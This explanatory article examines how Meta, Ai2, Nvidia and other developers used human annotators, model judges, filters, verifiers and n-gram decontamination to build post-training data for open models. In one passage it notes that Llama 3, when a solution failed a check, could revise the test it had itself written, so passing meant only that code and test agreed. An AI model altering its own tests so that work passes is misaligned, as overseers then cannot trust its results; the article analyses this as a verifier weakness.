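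Safety training relied mainly on human-generated data from vendors. It included harmful requests and borderline ones that only sound harmful, so that the model would not learn to refuse too much. Annotators wrote responses according to Meta's guidelines. Models generated more harmful requests to cover more kinds of attack and rewrote some refusals to improve their tone, and people edited some of the results. Meta found that it needed good safety data for each language and could not simply transfer its English data, because policies and their interpretation depend on local context.

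### How Meta checked the annotators' work

Human annotation also needed checking. In the Llama 2 project, data from different vendors and annotation platforms led to markedly different model performance. For Llama 3's preference data, Meta used quality analysis and human evaluation to revise its prompts and give annotators feedback. It also discarded pairs with similar replies, which removed some of the judgements that people were most likely to disagree about.

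The vendors' safety data contained errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the policies were subtle. Meta built AI-assisted annotation tools to help check it. When Meta trained Llama Guard 3, a separate model that detects unsafe requests and responses, it used both people and Llama 3 to clean the data. Meta found that human labels for users' requests were slightly better than Llama 3's, especially in borderline cases.

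In its experiments with images, Meta made corrections to the chosen reply optional for annotators, because more careful annotation improved quality but produced less data.

Meta does not report how often annotators agreed when they judged the same pair for training, or how much work it rejected, so readers cannot tell how reliable the annotations were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language-processing papers report human annotation, has a useful checklist in which ten items apply to any annotation project, including recruitment, training, expertise, education, pay, and the numbers of annotators and annotated items. By comparison, the Llama 3 report explains how Meta filtered the preference data and mentions vendors, linguists and native speakers, but does not give pay, the number of annotators or the total number of comparisons. Without these figures, a reader who can follow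 the procedure still cannot work out what it would cost to repeat.

### Could a recipe do without new human preferences?

Ai2 used GPT-4o as the judge for the final Tülu 3 preference mix and bought no new human preference labels, although volunteers and paid annotators had written some of the prompts. Lambert and colleagues reported that Tülu 3 performed better overall than Meta's post-trained versions of the same Llama 3.1 base models. This is good evidence that a team could match Meta's benchmark results without buying millions of human comparisons.

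It is weaker evidence that the comparisons had been unnecessary. Ai2 chose the benchmarks for its evaluation, and an average score may miss qualities that people notice in conversation. Ai2 also worked with stronger models than Meta had when it began, and its costs don't include the human work behind those models.

Nathan Lambert, one of the leaders of the Tülu 3 project, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to generate or supervise training data, but that within one to two years models were far better than people at writing answers. Scialom's experience suggests this happened earlier for ordinary chat, since he already preferred Llama 2's answers to those of its annotators. Judging answers may have taken longer to automate than writing them.

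In Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, Lambert found that in mid-2024 Apple, Meta and Nvidia all still combined human preferences with synthetic data, repeated training and extensive filtering. But the amount of human annotation varied widely. Nvidia said it used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples to post-train Nemotron-4 340B, half for SFT and half for preferences, while its synthetic data pipeline produced over 98 per cent of the data for SFT and preference tuning. Meta's 10 million examples were about 500 times as many, though Meta may have defined an example more broadly.

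### What later open-weight reports say about annotators

Nvidia kept collecting human preferences after Nemotron-4. The 10,000 preference examples for that model came from HelpSteer2, which Ai2 later left out of Tülu 3. In 2025 Nvidia released a successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, with more than 40,000 human-annotated examples covering general requests, science, code and several languages. That was four times as many as for Nemotron-4, but still few compared with Meta's.

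The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how far a model could get without any SFT. Its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1 describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began training the main R1 model on thousands of worked examples, and it lists corrections by human annotators among the methods it used to prepare them.

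R1 also reused some SFT data from the earlier DeepSeek-V3 for tasks such as writing and simple questions. Another DeepSeek model had written the responses in that data, and human annotators had checked them for accuracy. The R1 report alone therefore doesn't cover all the human work behind the model.

Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a more selective use of annotators. For the first reasoning examples, an earlier Qwen model generated several answers to each question, and people assessed the answers by hand when the model repeatedly failed to find a correct solution. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 says that the company combined human annotation with prompt engineering and automatic checks, and that models or people judged the candidate responses. Neither company says how many people did this work or how many examples they handled.

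These accounts suggest that annotators now write a smaller share of ordinary answers and do more checking, especially where models fail. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, likewise says in a summary of the book that human data remains important at the limits of what models can do and for establishing correct answers. This work plausibly requires more expertise, but the reports on R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 give too little information about the annotators to confirm it.

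It is even less clear whether the total amount of annotation has fallen. Nvidia reported using far fewer human examples than Meta, but Meta's annotation increased between Llama 2 and Llama 3. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still mention annotators, but they don't give the figures needed to tell whether they use fewer of them or report less about their work.

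## Who set the rules that score and filter synthetic data?

Models wrote most of the replies in these training sets, far more than anyone could read, so developers used scripts and other models to score the replies and discard the bad ones. For each filter, a person chose what to score, which scale to use, and how high a score an example needed. Stricter rules sometimes produced worse models, and developers usually discovered this only after training on the filtered data.

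### Keeping the best of 10 to 30 replies

Meta's main way of selecting replies for Llama 3 was rejection sampling, in which the reward model picked one of typically 10 to 30 replies. If *r* is the reward model's score for a reply to the prompt *x*, and there are *K* replies, the one that goes into the training data is

$$y^*=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_K\}} r(x,y)$$

This rule only compares the replies with each other and has no minimum score, so a prompt with 30 bad replies still adds one of them to the data. A larger *K* makes a good reply more likely, but it uses more compute and gives the reward model more chances to pick a reply it overrates. Meta does not explain how it chose 10 to 30.

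Engineers also decided which model wrote the replies. They usually chose the best model from the previous training round, but sometimes used one that was better at a particular skill, such as the code specialist for programming prompts. In later rounds they added system prompts to steer tone, style and format. For code, these prompts led to more comments and clearer variable names.

The team set extra rules for other languages. In the early rounds, it varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, between 0.2 and 1. High temperatures made replies more creative but also made the model switch languages for no reason, so the team fixed the value at 0.6 for the last round. It also checked that each reply matched the language and script of its prompt before the reward model scored it. For example, a request in Hindi written in Latin letters should not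 get an answer in Devanagari.

Ai2 tried rejection sampling for Tülu 3 and dropped it because the gains were minimal for the compute it took. Lambert and colleagues found that publicly available judges could be poor at identifying the best reply. Results were much better when the original reply was among the candidates than when the judge had to pick a new one. Meta may have had more success because it trained its reward model on its own large collection of human comparisons.

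### What Meta removed afterwards

In the early rounds, Meta's team noticed too many emojis and exclamation marks in the data and wrote rules to delete or edit such examples. The team also looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry", but only limited their share of the data, since an assistant sometimes has good reason to apologise.

Models did the rest of the scoring. A version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 sorted the examples by topic, first into broad groups such as mathematical reasoning and then into narrower ones such as geometry. The reward model gave each example a quality score, and those in the top quarter counted as high quality. Llama 3 gave a second score, rating general English on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and code on a two-point scale for bugs and the user's intention. On this second score, only examples with full marks counted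 as high quality.

The two scores often disagreed. Meta kept an example if it counted as high quality on either score, because this found the largest share of good examples in an internal test set. That result is expected, since keeping everything that passes either filter can never find fewer good examples than using one filter alone. It can also let in more bad examples, and Meta gives no figures for those.

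Meta measured difficulty in two ways. It had Llama 3 tag the separate intentions in each prompt, assuming that more intentions make a task more complex. A request to fix a program, explain the bug and write a test might count as three. Meta also had Llama 3 rate the difficulty of whole conversations on a three-point scale.

These scores then helped decide which near-duplicates to keep. Meta used RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, to group similar conversations. Within each group, a script sorted the conversations by quality score multiplied by difficulty score and worked down the list. It kept conversation *i* only if

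$$\max_{j\in S}\cos(e_i,e_j)<\tau$$

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is a list of numbers representing the conversation's meaning, *S* contains the conversations that the script has already seen in that group, and τ is the threshold. The cosine approaches 1 as two conversations become more alike. If two are almost identical, the one with the higher product survives. A hard conversation can therefore displace an easier one of slightly better quality.

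| Filter for Llama 3 | Cut-off that Meta published | What Meta left out |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | The best of typically 10 to 30 replies | Any comparison of different numbers of replies |
| Unwanted phrasing | None | The full list of phrases and their permitted share |
| Quality, by reward model | Top quarter of scores | How many bad examples passed |
| Quality, by Llama 3 | Full marks | How many bad examples passed |
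| Difficulty | None | The score an example needed, if there was a minimum |
| Near-duplicates | None | The similarity threshold and the number of groups |
| Single-step tool use | Calls must run and have the right format; about 30 per cent failed | Nothing obvious |

Anyone repeating the near-duplicate filter would have to choose τ again and decide whether repetition is a problem at all, which depends on the stage of training. Lambert and colleagues enlarged a preference dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing up more replies to the same prompts. The average score after DPO hardly changed, and some scores fell slightly.

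Repeated prompts were more useful for teaching a model to reason. The researcher who led Olmo 3's post-training for code wrote in *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a blog post from the day of the release, that models that write long reasoning often benefit from many different responses to one prompt.

### How a strict code filter removed the hard problems

Meta could run the programs in its purpose-built coding data to check whether they worked. Replies from rejection sampling were harder to test because they mix code with ordinary text. They may also contain pseudo-code or edits to a few lines of a longer program, neither of which runs on its own. Meta therefore used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score these replies, with one point for correct code and one for good style, and kept only those with both points.

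Benchmark scores fell, and Meta found that the filter had removed a disproportionate number of examples with hard prompts. Filtering by success naturally does this, since a model makes more mistakes on harder problems. For example, if 90 of 100 replies to easy problems pass but only 30 of 100 replies to hard ones do, the hard problems drop from half of the data to a quarter. Requiring the point for style could make this worse, because a correct but untidy solution to a hard problem also fails the filter.

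To repair the data without lowering the standard, Meta had the replies to some of the most challenging examples revised until they earned both points. Meta says this balance of quality and difficulty gave the best results. But it doesn't publish the size of the original drop or the number of revised replies, and it reports no trial in which it accepted replies with one point. Its account is good evidence that the strict filter did harm, but not that rewriting was the best remedy.

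The purpose-built coding data already included a similar repair, in which Llama 3 revised solutions that failed a check. About 20 per cent of solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision, so discarding every solution that failed the first check would have lost them. However, after a failed test the model could change either its program or the test, which it had also written, so passing meant only that the two agreed. Meta acknowledges that this only approximates correctness.

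### Choosing a judge for Tülu 3

Ai2 adapted its rules for preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which also used model ratings. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and a script used each reply's mean rating to pick the pair.

Suppose the four replies to a prompt have mean scores of 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 2. The first becomes the chosen reply, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected one. The two replies could differ by as much as 2.75 points or as little as 0.25, the equivalent of one point on one aspect. Meta was stricter with its human comparisons and discarded pairs in which the annotator saw little difference. Averaging the scores gives the four aspects equal weight, so a reply with a factual error can still be chosen if it is helpful enough.

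To choose the judge, Lambert and colleagues had five models rate the same replies to 10,000 prompts, trained a model with DPO on each set of ratings, and ran the usual tests on each trained model.

| Judge | Average over all tests | IFEval (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
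| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The averages span only 0.7 points. When the team repeated its 8-billion-parameter SFT run with different random seeds, the averages varied by 0.3, the same as the gap between first and third place here. The order of the top judges could therefore easily be chance, although the smaller Llama model's score on AlpacaEval looks worse. Ai2 picked GPT-4o mainly for practical reasons, such as its price per request and how fast it processed large batches.

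These scores measure how useful each judge's ratings were for training, not how well the judge agrees with people. Ai2 measured agreement when choosing a judge for HREF, a test of instruction following that it built for Tülu 3. It collected four human judgements on each pair of replies and compared the majority view with several models' judgements. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people most often, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, although it had come last at rating training data. On two of HREF's eleven task types, comparing a reply's wording and meaning with a human-written answer worked better than any LLM judge. A team that chose one judge for every task from a single comparison could easily choose badly.

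The replies matter as well as the ratings. Ai2 took the prompts from three existing preference datasets, generated new replies and rated them with its own procedure. DPO worked better on the new versions than on the originals. Both the replies and the ratings had changed, so this result supports the procedure as a whole but is weak evidence about the judge.

### When 66,000 pairs became 26,000

Ai2 could check GPT-4o's choices with a program when a prompt contained a verifiable constraint, such as a word limit. The team generated more than 66,000 additional preference pairs from instructions with such a constraint added. It then ran the program on every chosen reply and kept only the pairs in which that reply satisfied the constraint, which left about 26,000.

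In roughly 60 per cent of the pairs, then, the reply that GPT-4o rated highest broke the rule in the prompt. GPT-4o may have overlooked the violation or given too much weight to other qualities. All four replies may also have broken the rule, in which case any judge would have had to pick a flawed one. The published figures don't show which happened more often.

Adding the cleaned set raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by only one point and slightly lowered the average over all tests. Combining it with the persona pairs, in which the rejected reply ignores a constraint by design, gave the best IFEval score but again a slightly lower average. Lambert and colleagues therefore used an unverified set together with the persona pairs for the final 8-billion-parameter model.

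Verification may have helped so little for two reasons. DPO learns from the difference between two replies, so a chosen reply that runs over its word limit can still be useful for training if it is clearer or more accurate than the rejected one. The filter also removed about 40,000 prompts, and the team had found that DPO improves with more unique prompts. The experiment changed both the number of pairs and their correctness. Comparing the 26,000 verified pairs with 26,000 random ones would have separated the two effects.

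Ai2 relied even more on differences between replies for the Think version of Olmo 3, and used no judge for these pairs. A Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote every chosen reply, and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected reply. The assumption is that the larger model reasons better. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen replies for unsuitable topics and mentions of other models, but left the rejected ones unfiltered because their mistakes might provide a useful contrast.

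Further SFT on the larger model's replies made Olmo 3 worse, but using those replies in DPO, paired with weaker ones, made it better. A quality score for each reply on its own could not have predicted both results.

### What should a verifier accept?

Reinforcement learning depends more directly on having a correct verifier, because the model learns to produce whatever the verifier rewards. For RLVR, Tülu 3 used 7,473 grade-school maths problems, 7,500 competition maths problems and 14,973 instructions with constraints. Each type of constraint had its own verifier.

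Lambert and colleagues fixed the reward at 10 after pilot runs, and set a penalty of 10 for any response that reached the length limit before it was finished. They also tried adding the reward model's score to the verifier's reward, but the results were noisier, and scores on grade-school maths were better with the verifier alone.

The Tulu 3 team chose different RLVR tasks for different model sizes. The 405-billion-parameter model already did so well on grade-school maths before RLVR that the team dropped those problems. They also dropped the instructions with constraints, which hadn't helped much in early runs, and trained only on competition maths.

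Olmo 3 needed verifiers for more kinds of task. The maths verifier puts answers into a standard form and uses SymPy, an algebra program, to check whether two expressions are equal. Otherwise, it might reject 0.5 when the known answer is 1/2. For instruction-following tasks, a response earns the reward only if it satisfies every constraint, and there can be up to five. For code, the team tried rewarding the share of tests that a program passed and also tried rewarding only programs that passed every test.

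Conversations have no such tests, so Qwen 3 32B scored each response from 0 to 1, comparing it with a reference answer if there was one. Ettinger and colleagues also built verifiers for puzzles and response length, but left them out because they did not improve results.

A verifier needs a rule for finding the answer in a response. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes formatting as a considerable source of odd test scores. A verifier may look for the answer in a box or the program in a marked block, and a model can lose the point for a correct solution by putting it elsewhere. The post recommends stating the format clearly in the test prompt and training the model on the same format.

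The verifier for code also needed test cases, and for most problems a model wrote them. GPT-4.1 rewrote each problem to make it clearer and wrote a Python solution and tests. A script then ran the solution and discarded the problem if the solution passed fewer than 80 per cent of the tests. Otherwise, the script kept the problem and deleted the tests that had failed.

This rule is based on a guess that a few failures suggest faulty tests, while many suggest a faulty solution or a badly worded problem. The researcher chose the 80 per cent threshold and mentions no trials of other values. The procedure yielded about 187,000 problems for use in SFT or reinforcement learning. Since GPT-4.1 wrote both the solution and the tests, a mistake that appeared in both would have passed the filter at any threshold.

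Another weakness of the generated tests was their short inputs, which let a slow program pass as easily as a fast one and earn the same reward. Olmo 3 improved on two simpler coding benchmarks but made little progress on LiveCodeBench, which includes problems that slow programs cannot solve in time. The researcher looked through many of the model's responses and saw that it was learning brute-force solutions, which try every possibility.

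To make the verifier stricter, the researcher turned to SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset with tests from real programming competitions. Some of these tests were hundreds of megabytes, and running thousands at once used up the machines' memory, so the team moved the checks to a cloud service. LiveCodeBench scores were still lower than the researcher wanted. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen methods that a model already tries occasionally, and this model rarely tried efficient ones. SFT on reasoning from QwQ, a stronger model, helped a great deal.

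### How easy is too easy?

A verifier can be accurate and still provide no useful signal. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training compares each response with the group's average. The advantage of response *i*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for the response and *G* is the number of responses in the group. If every response is correct, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The compute that went into writing the responses is wasted.

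Ettinger and colleagues reduced this waste by removing easy prompts before training the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The model answered each prompt eight times, and they removed those it answered correctly at least six times, a pass rate above 62.5 per cent. According to *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, they kept the prompts that the model never solved because they hoped it would learn to solve some of them during training.

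The 62.5 per cent cut-off does not follow from the mathematics. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that eight responses all get the same result is *p*<sup>8</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>. For a problem that it solves 75 per cent of the time, that is about 10 per cent. The model would still have learned something from the other 90 per cent of groups of eight responses, but the filter removes most such problems. Eight attempts are also a small sample, so a problem that the model solves half the time has about a one-in-seven chance of producing six or more correct answers, in which case the filter discards it as too easy.

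Ai2 didn't have the time or compute to repeat the procedure for the 32-billion-parameter model, so it started from the prompts filtered for the smaller one. During training, a program skipped any group with identical rewards and used another instead. This rule doesn't require anyone to choose a pass rate, and it adjusts as the model improves, whereas a list made before training becomes outdated.

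Some of the conversation prompts went through a different filter. Another model answered each one eight times, and a script compared the answers with a reference using the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of the answer that also appears in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference that appears in the answer. The team removed prompts with an average below 0.1, which were probably noisy or too hard, and those above 0.8. F1 depends on shared wording, so a good answer in different words can score low. The lower cut-off may have removed some suitable prompts.

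### Should wrong reasoning be removed?

For SFT, Olmo 3's filters removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, mentions of other developers, too much repetition or too many Chinese characters. The team also removed or reduced unsuitable topics, including simple greetings, which were too numerous. Unlike Meta, Ai2 published its filter scripts, so readers can look up the limit on repetition.

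*Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* reports that removing incorrect responses, which for code means programs that fail their tests, can often hurt a model that is learning to reason at length. But the researcher found that keeping only correct programs helped models that answer directly.

The post offers two explanations. The first is that varied reasoning may matter more than correct conclusions, since a long attempt can contain many sensible steps before it goes wrong. The second is that the filter may remove hard problems, as Meta's did. If a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one 16 times each, and solves the easy one 15 times and the hard one twice, the hard problem's share of the responses falls from half before filtering to 2 of 17 afterwards.

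The two explanations call for different remedies. If the loss of hard problems is the cause, a team could generate more attempts until each hard problem has enough correct ones. If variety matters, the team should keep some of the failed attempts. The post includes no scores that would help decide between them, so the finding rests on one experienced researcher's account of many trials.

Ai2 did not apply the finding to all of its data. Ettinger and colleagues say they used tests to filter the Python responses for correctness, and also discarded responses that broke a constraint. They describe no check of the answers for the large set of maths problems from OpenThoughts3. They kept every complete solution and had QwQ-32B redo the incomplete ones with a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000. Raising the limit probably kept some hard problems in the set, since these tend to need longer reasoning.

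The researcher advises trusting experimental results over the feeling that "I don't think this data looks good". That requires training a model for each version of a filter, and in reinforcement learning Ai2 lacked the resources to test every dataset and setting. Neither account of Olmo 3 compares the 80 per cent or 62.5 per cent cut-offs with other values, and a pass rate measured on one model may be wrong for the next.

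## How were benchmark questions found and removed from the training data?

Experimental results are reliable only if the model hasn't already seen the test questions. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a benchmark. If it then memorises the answers to a tenth of the questions from a new dataset, its score rises to 46 per cent (0.9 × 40 + 10) with no gain in ability. Those six points would raise the average across Tülu 3's twelve tests by half a point, which is more than the smallest Tülu 3 model gained from RLVR.

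Researchers call this overlap contamination, and removing it decontamination. Contamination also affects later decisions. A contaminated dataset looks valuable, so a team may keep it and look for more like it. When the team compares saved versions of the model, it may pick the one that has memorised the most benchmark questions. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) warns that contamination can therefore lead to a worse final model as well as inflated scores.

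### The matching rule for Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues compared benchmark questions only with the prompts in the training data, because developers often replace the answers with new ones. In longer conversations, they used only the user's messages. Their method looks for 8-grams, which are sequences of eight consecutive tokens. A token in a test question counts as a match if it lies in an 8-gram that also appears in a training example. The rule flags a test question *t* if

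$$\max_{d\in D}\frac{m(t,d)}{|t|}>0.5$$

where |*t*| is the number of tokens in the question, *D* is the training dataset, and *m*(*t*, *d*) is the number of tokens in the question that match the training example *d*. All the matches must come from one example, so common phrases scattered across thousands of prompts don't add up. The team considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped in this way with more than 2 per cent of the questions in any benchmark.

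For example, suppose a test question has 40 tokens and shares runs of 14 and 10 tokens with one training prompt. The rule flags the question because 24 of its tokens, or 60 per cent, match. In a benchmark of 164 questions, such as the coding test HumanEval, three flagged questions would be 1.8 per cent and four would be 2.4 per cent, so four are enough to make the whole dataset count as contaminated.

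The rule can catch a maths problem in which only the numbers differ. If only the 13th and 27th of 40 tokens are different, the remaining runs of 12, 13 and 13 tokens all match, and the overlap is 95 per cent. But if rewording changes every eighth token, the longest shared run is seven tokens and the overlap is zero, even though 35 of the 40 tokens are the same.

### What people decided

Lambert and colleagues tried three ways of matching: comparing whole prompts, comparing n-grams (sequences of *n* tokens, here eight), and comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). N-gram matching gave the most useful results. Embeddings can in principle detect paraphrases, but the team found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on a similar subject. For example, two unrelated problems about the speed of trains might have embeddings as similar as those of two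 versions of the same problem.

They don't explain why they chose 50 per cent and 2 per cent as the thresholds.

Tulu 3 removed the whole dataset if it overlapped with a held-out benchmark, one whose scores weren't looked at during development. If a dataset overlapped with a development benchmark, Tulu 3 removed all of it only when doing so did not significantly affect the model's performance. Otherwise, it deleted only the matching examples.

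The team doesn't say how large a drop in score counted as significant. A drop after removing a dataset is also ambiguous, because the dataset may have raised the score through useful training examples or only through leaked questions. Deleting only the matching examples is a reasonable compromise if the matching finds most of the leaked questions.

### Contamination in public datasets

Lambert and colleagues list nine public datasets that overlapped with more than 5 per cent of at least one benchmark. The table shows the highest overlap for each dataset.

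| Dataset | Benchmark | Share of benchmark questions with a match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval (coding) | 70.7% | Cleaned |
| WildChat, GPT-4 part | Do-Anything-Now (safety) | 54.0% | Cleaned |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now (safety) | 39.7% | Cleaned |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH (competition maths) | 18.2% | Cleaned |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest (safety) | 8.2% | Cleaned |
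| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Do-Anything-Now (safety) | 90.3% | Left out |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH (competition maths) | 30.7% | Left out |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval (chat) | 19.2% | Left out |
| Open Assistant 2 | AlpacaEval (chat) | 18.3% | Left out |

LMSYS-Chat-1M overlapped with ten benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues warn that collections of real chatbot conversations are likely to contain test questions, presumably because people paste them into chatbots. Benchmarks can also copy from users. Do-Anything-Now consists of prompts that users were already sharing to get around chatbots' safety training, so the benchmark and the conversations may have a common source.

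Cleaning removed 11.3 per cent of NuminaMath-TIR, or roughly 8,000 maths problems. It removed 5.4 per cent of the WildChat data, 1.1 per cent of WildGuardMix and 0.7 per cent of WildJailbreak. The material removed from WildChat included matches for more than half of the questions in one benchmark, despite being a small share of the dataset.

The team ran several rounds of decontamination while developing the SFT mix, and two intermediate versions scored slightly lower as a result. The team accepted the lower scores because they were more likely to reflect what the model could do.

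### How Meta estimated the effect of contamination

Meta used a weaker check for Llama 3's post-training data, removing only exact matches with benchmark prompts. A copied maths problem with one number changed would therefore have passed.

For the pretraining data, Meta estimated how much contamination had affected the scores. As with Tülu 3, it measured the share of each test question's tokens that lay in an 8-gram from the training data, but the matches could come from anywhere in the pretraining text. It then compared the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the questions that counted as clean:

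$$\text{estimated gain}=\text{score}_{\text{all}}-\text{score}_{\text{clean}}$$

For each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest statistically significant gain, so the published gains are high estimates by design.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the estimated effect of contamination on scores varied widely. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 85 per cent of the questions counted as contaminated, and the estimated gain was between 14 and 15 points for all three model sizes. In Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, 52 per cent counted as contaminated, but the estimated gain was less than 2 points. The estimate for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, reached 41 points for the largest model, but only 5 per cent of its questions counted as clean, and those may simply have been harder than the rest.

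So many questions in HumanEval and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) contained matching 8-grams that Meta couldn't get a good estimate. Meta describes contamination analysis as an open research problem.

Meta also left the training questions of common benchmarks out of the last part of pretraining. In an experiment, adding the training questions from GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, and MATH had improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K and 6.4 per cent on MATH. The largest model barely improved. Benchmark makers publish these questions for training, and Ai2 openly used both sets for RLVR. However, training on them makes it harder to tell whether a model is good at maths or at one style of question.

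### Olmo 3's decontamination tool

For Olmo 3, Ai2 built a tool called decon to remove benchmark questions from the data for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. Ettinger and colleagues focused on midtraining because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

The tool first samples n-grams at regular intervals in each document and looks them up in an index of benchmark text. If it finds a match, it counts how many neighbouring n-grams on both sides also match. It removes the document if the count is above a threshold. Most documents contain no match, so the tool can skip the slower second step for them.

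Ettinger and colleagues set the threshold by repeatedly reading through results, trying to catch real contamination without deleting too much harmless text. They also found that the tool's first version missed SQuAD v2, a reading test, because the data had been prepared incorrectly. It also handled DROP badly, because that benchmark pairs short questions with long passages. The team changed the tool to check questions, answers and passages separately. For multiple-choice tests, they had it compare the full answers instead of the letters A to D.

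Ai2 found entire test and validation sets in the midtraining data, many inside templates that added a few words between the question and the answer. Much of this came from existing collections such as Flan, which was built from benchmark data. Ai2 removed more than 60,000 training examples for DROP alone. It removed all parts of each benchmark, including the official training questions, because it used some of them to test its base models.

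To measure the effect, the team repeated the 100-billion-token midtraining run with uncleaned data. The model trained on clean data scored substantially lower on DROP, SQuAD and a maths test, though some of the difference may be because it had less practice with similar questions. GSM8K had leaked completely into the uncleaned data, yet the clean model did better on it. Ettinger and colleagues cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked questions were in a different format from the test.

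Contamination also distorted the comparison between midtraining mixes. The fifth candidate mix averaged 53.1 on Ai2's tests and the third averaged 50.7, but only the fifth was free of contamination, so the real improvement was probably larger than 2.4 points.

For post-training, Ai2 went back to the Tülu 3 rule and added exceptions to reduce false alarms. Researchers inspected the matches for each task and listed generic phrases to ignore. In maths data, they also ignored matches made up mostly of single characters, since unrelated equations often share strings of symbols.

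*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Ai2's 8-gram search should have found exact copies, so the team probably applied it incorrectly. Ai2 has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because Ai2 had published the data.

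### What does n-gram matching miss?

The study mainly aimed to find what its researchers call semantic duplicates. These are training examples worded differently from a test question but so similar in content that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. One example is a Python function that flattens nested lists, a task that also appears in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems.

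The researchers computed embeddings for all the Olmo 3 post-training datasets they studied and for 1 per cent of the pretraining data. For each question in MBPP and in a set of CodeForces competition problems, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each dataset and had an LLM judge decide which were duplicates. They checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It rarely marked an unrelated pair as a duplicate but missed some real duplicates, so the duplicate counts are probably too low.

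At least one duplicate was found for every MBPP question and for 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems. Olmo 3's decontamination procedure removed 5.83 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10 per cent of the MBPP duplicates. Combining it with six other methods raised these figures only to 10.87 and 0.57 per cent.

The definition of a duplicate is broad, and many MBPP tasks are elementary. Any large collection of Python code will include functions that flatten lists, and training on them teaches a model some Python. In one experiment, training on rewritten MBPP questions also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0, which looks more like real learning than memorisation.

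The evidence from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, is more worrying. The researchers trained three base models on 10,000 SFT examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by rewritten versions of half the MuSR questions. The models trained on the rewritten questions scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which they hadn't seen in any form, than those trained on clean data. Olmo 3 showed no gain on a related test, but its scores there were already close to guessing, so this is weak evidence that the skill did not transfer.

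Spiesberger and colleagues call this amount of contamination realistic because each question had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, a rate they estimated from MBPP. But they found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, and few developers would accidentally devote 5 per cent of an SFT mix to one benchmark. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also came from a fall in the clean model's score, from 57.4 to 51.0, late in training. The experiment shows that reworded questions can inflate a score, but it doesn't measure how much they inflated any published score.

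Translation creates a similar problem, because a German version of an English maths problem shares almost no 8-grams with the original. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large translated corpus, cites earlier evidence that translated test questions can still inflate scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports 8-gram matches in at most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any type of data. It also says that this search cannot find paraphrases or translations, so the figure does not include them.

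### Attempts to catch reworded questions

Some teams now combine n-gram matching with other methods. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team building a cybersecurity model searched for 8-grams, then for training examples whose embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95 to a test question. The team expected exact matching to catch anything above 0.95 and treated anything below 0.75 as unrelated. This method adds two more thresholds to set by hand and does not solve the problem Ai2 had with similar subjects. Spiesberger and colleagues sampled pairs from the Olmo 3 data and found that even above a similarity of 0.8, only 60 to 85 per cent were duplicates.

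The researchers who built OpenThoughts3, the largest source of SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think, tested their rule for finding benchmark questions before relying on it. They took questions from three benchmarks, altered some of them in three ways, and mixed them with new questions they had written by hand. They then adjusted the rule until it missed only 12 of the 3,092 contaminated items (*OpenThoughts* (2025)). This is better evidence than a low count of matches, but it covers only the alterations the researchers thought of.

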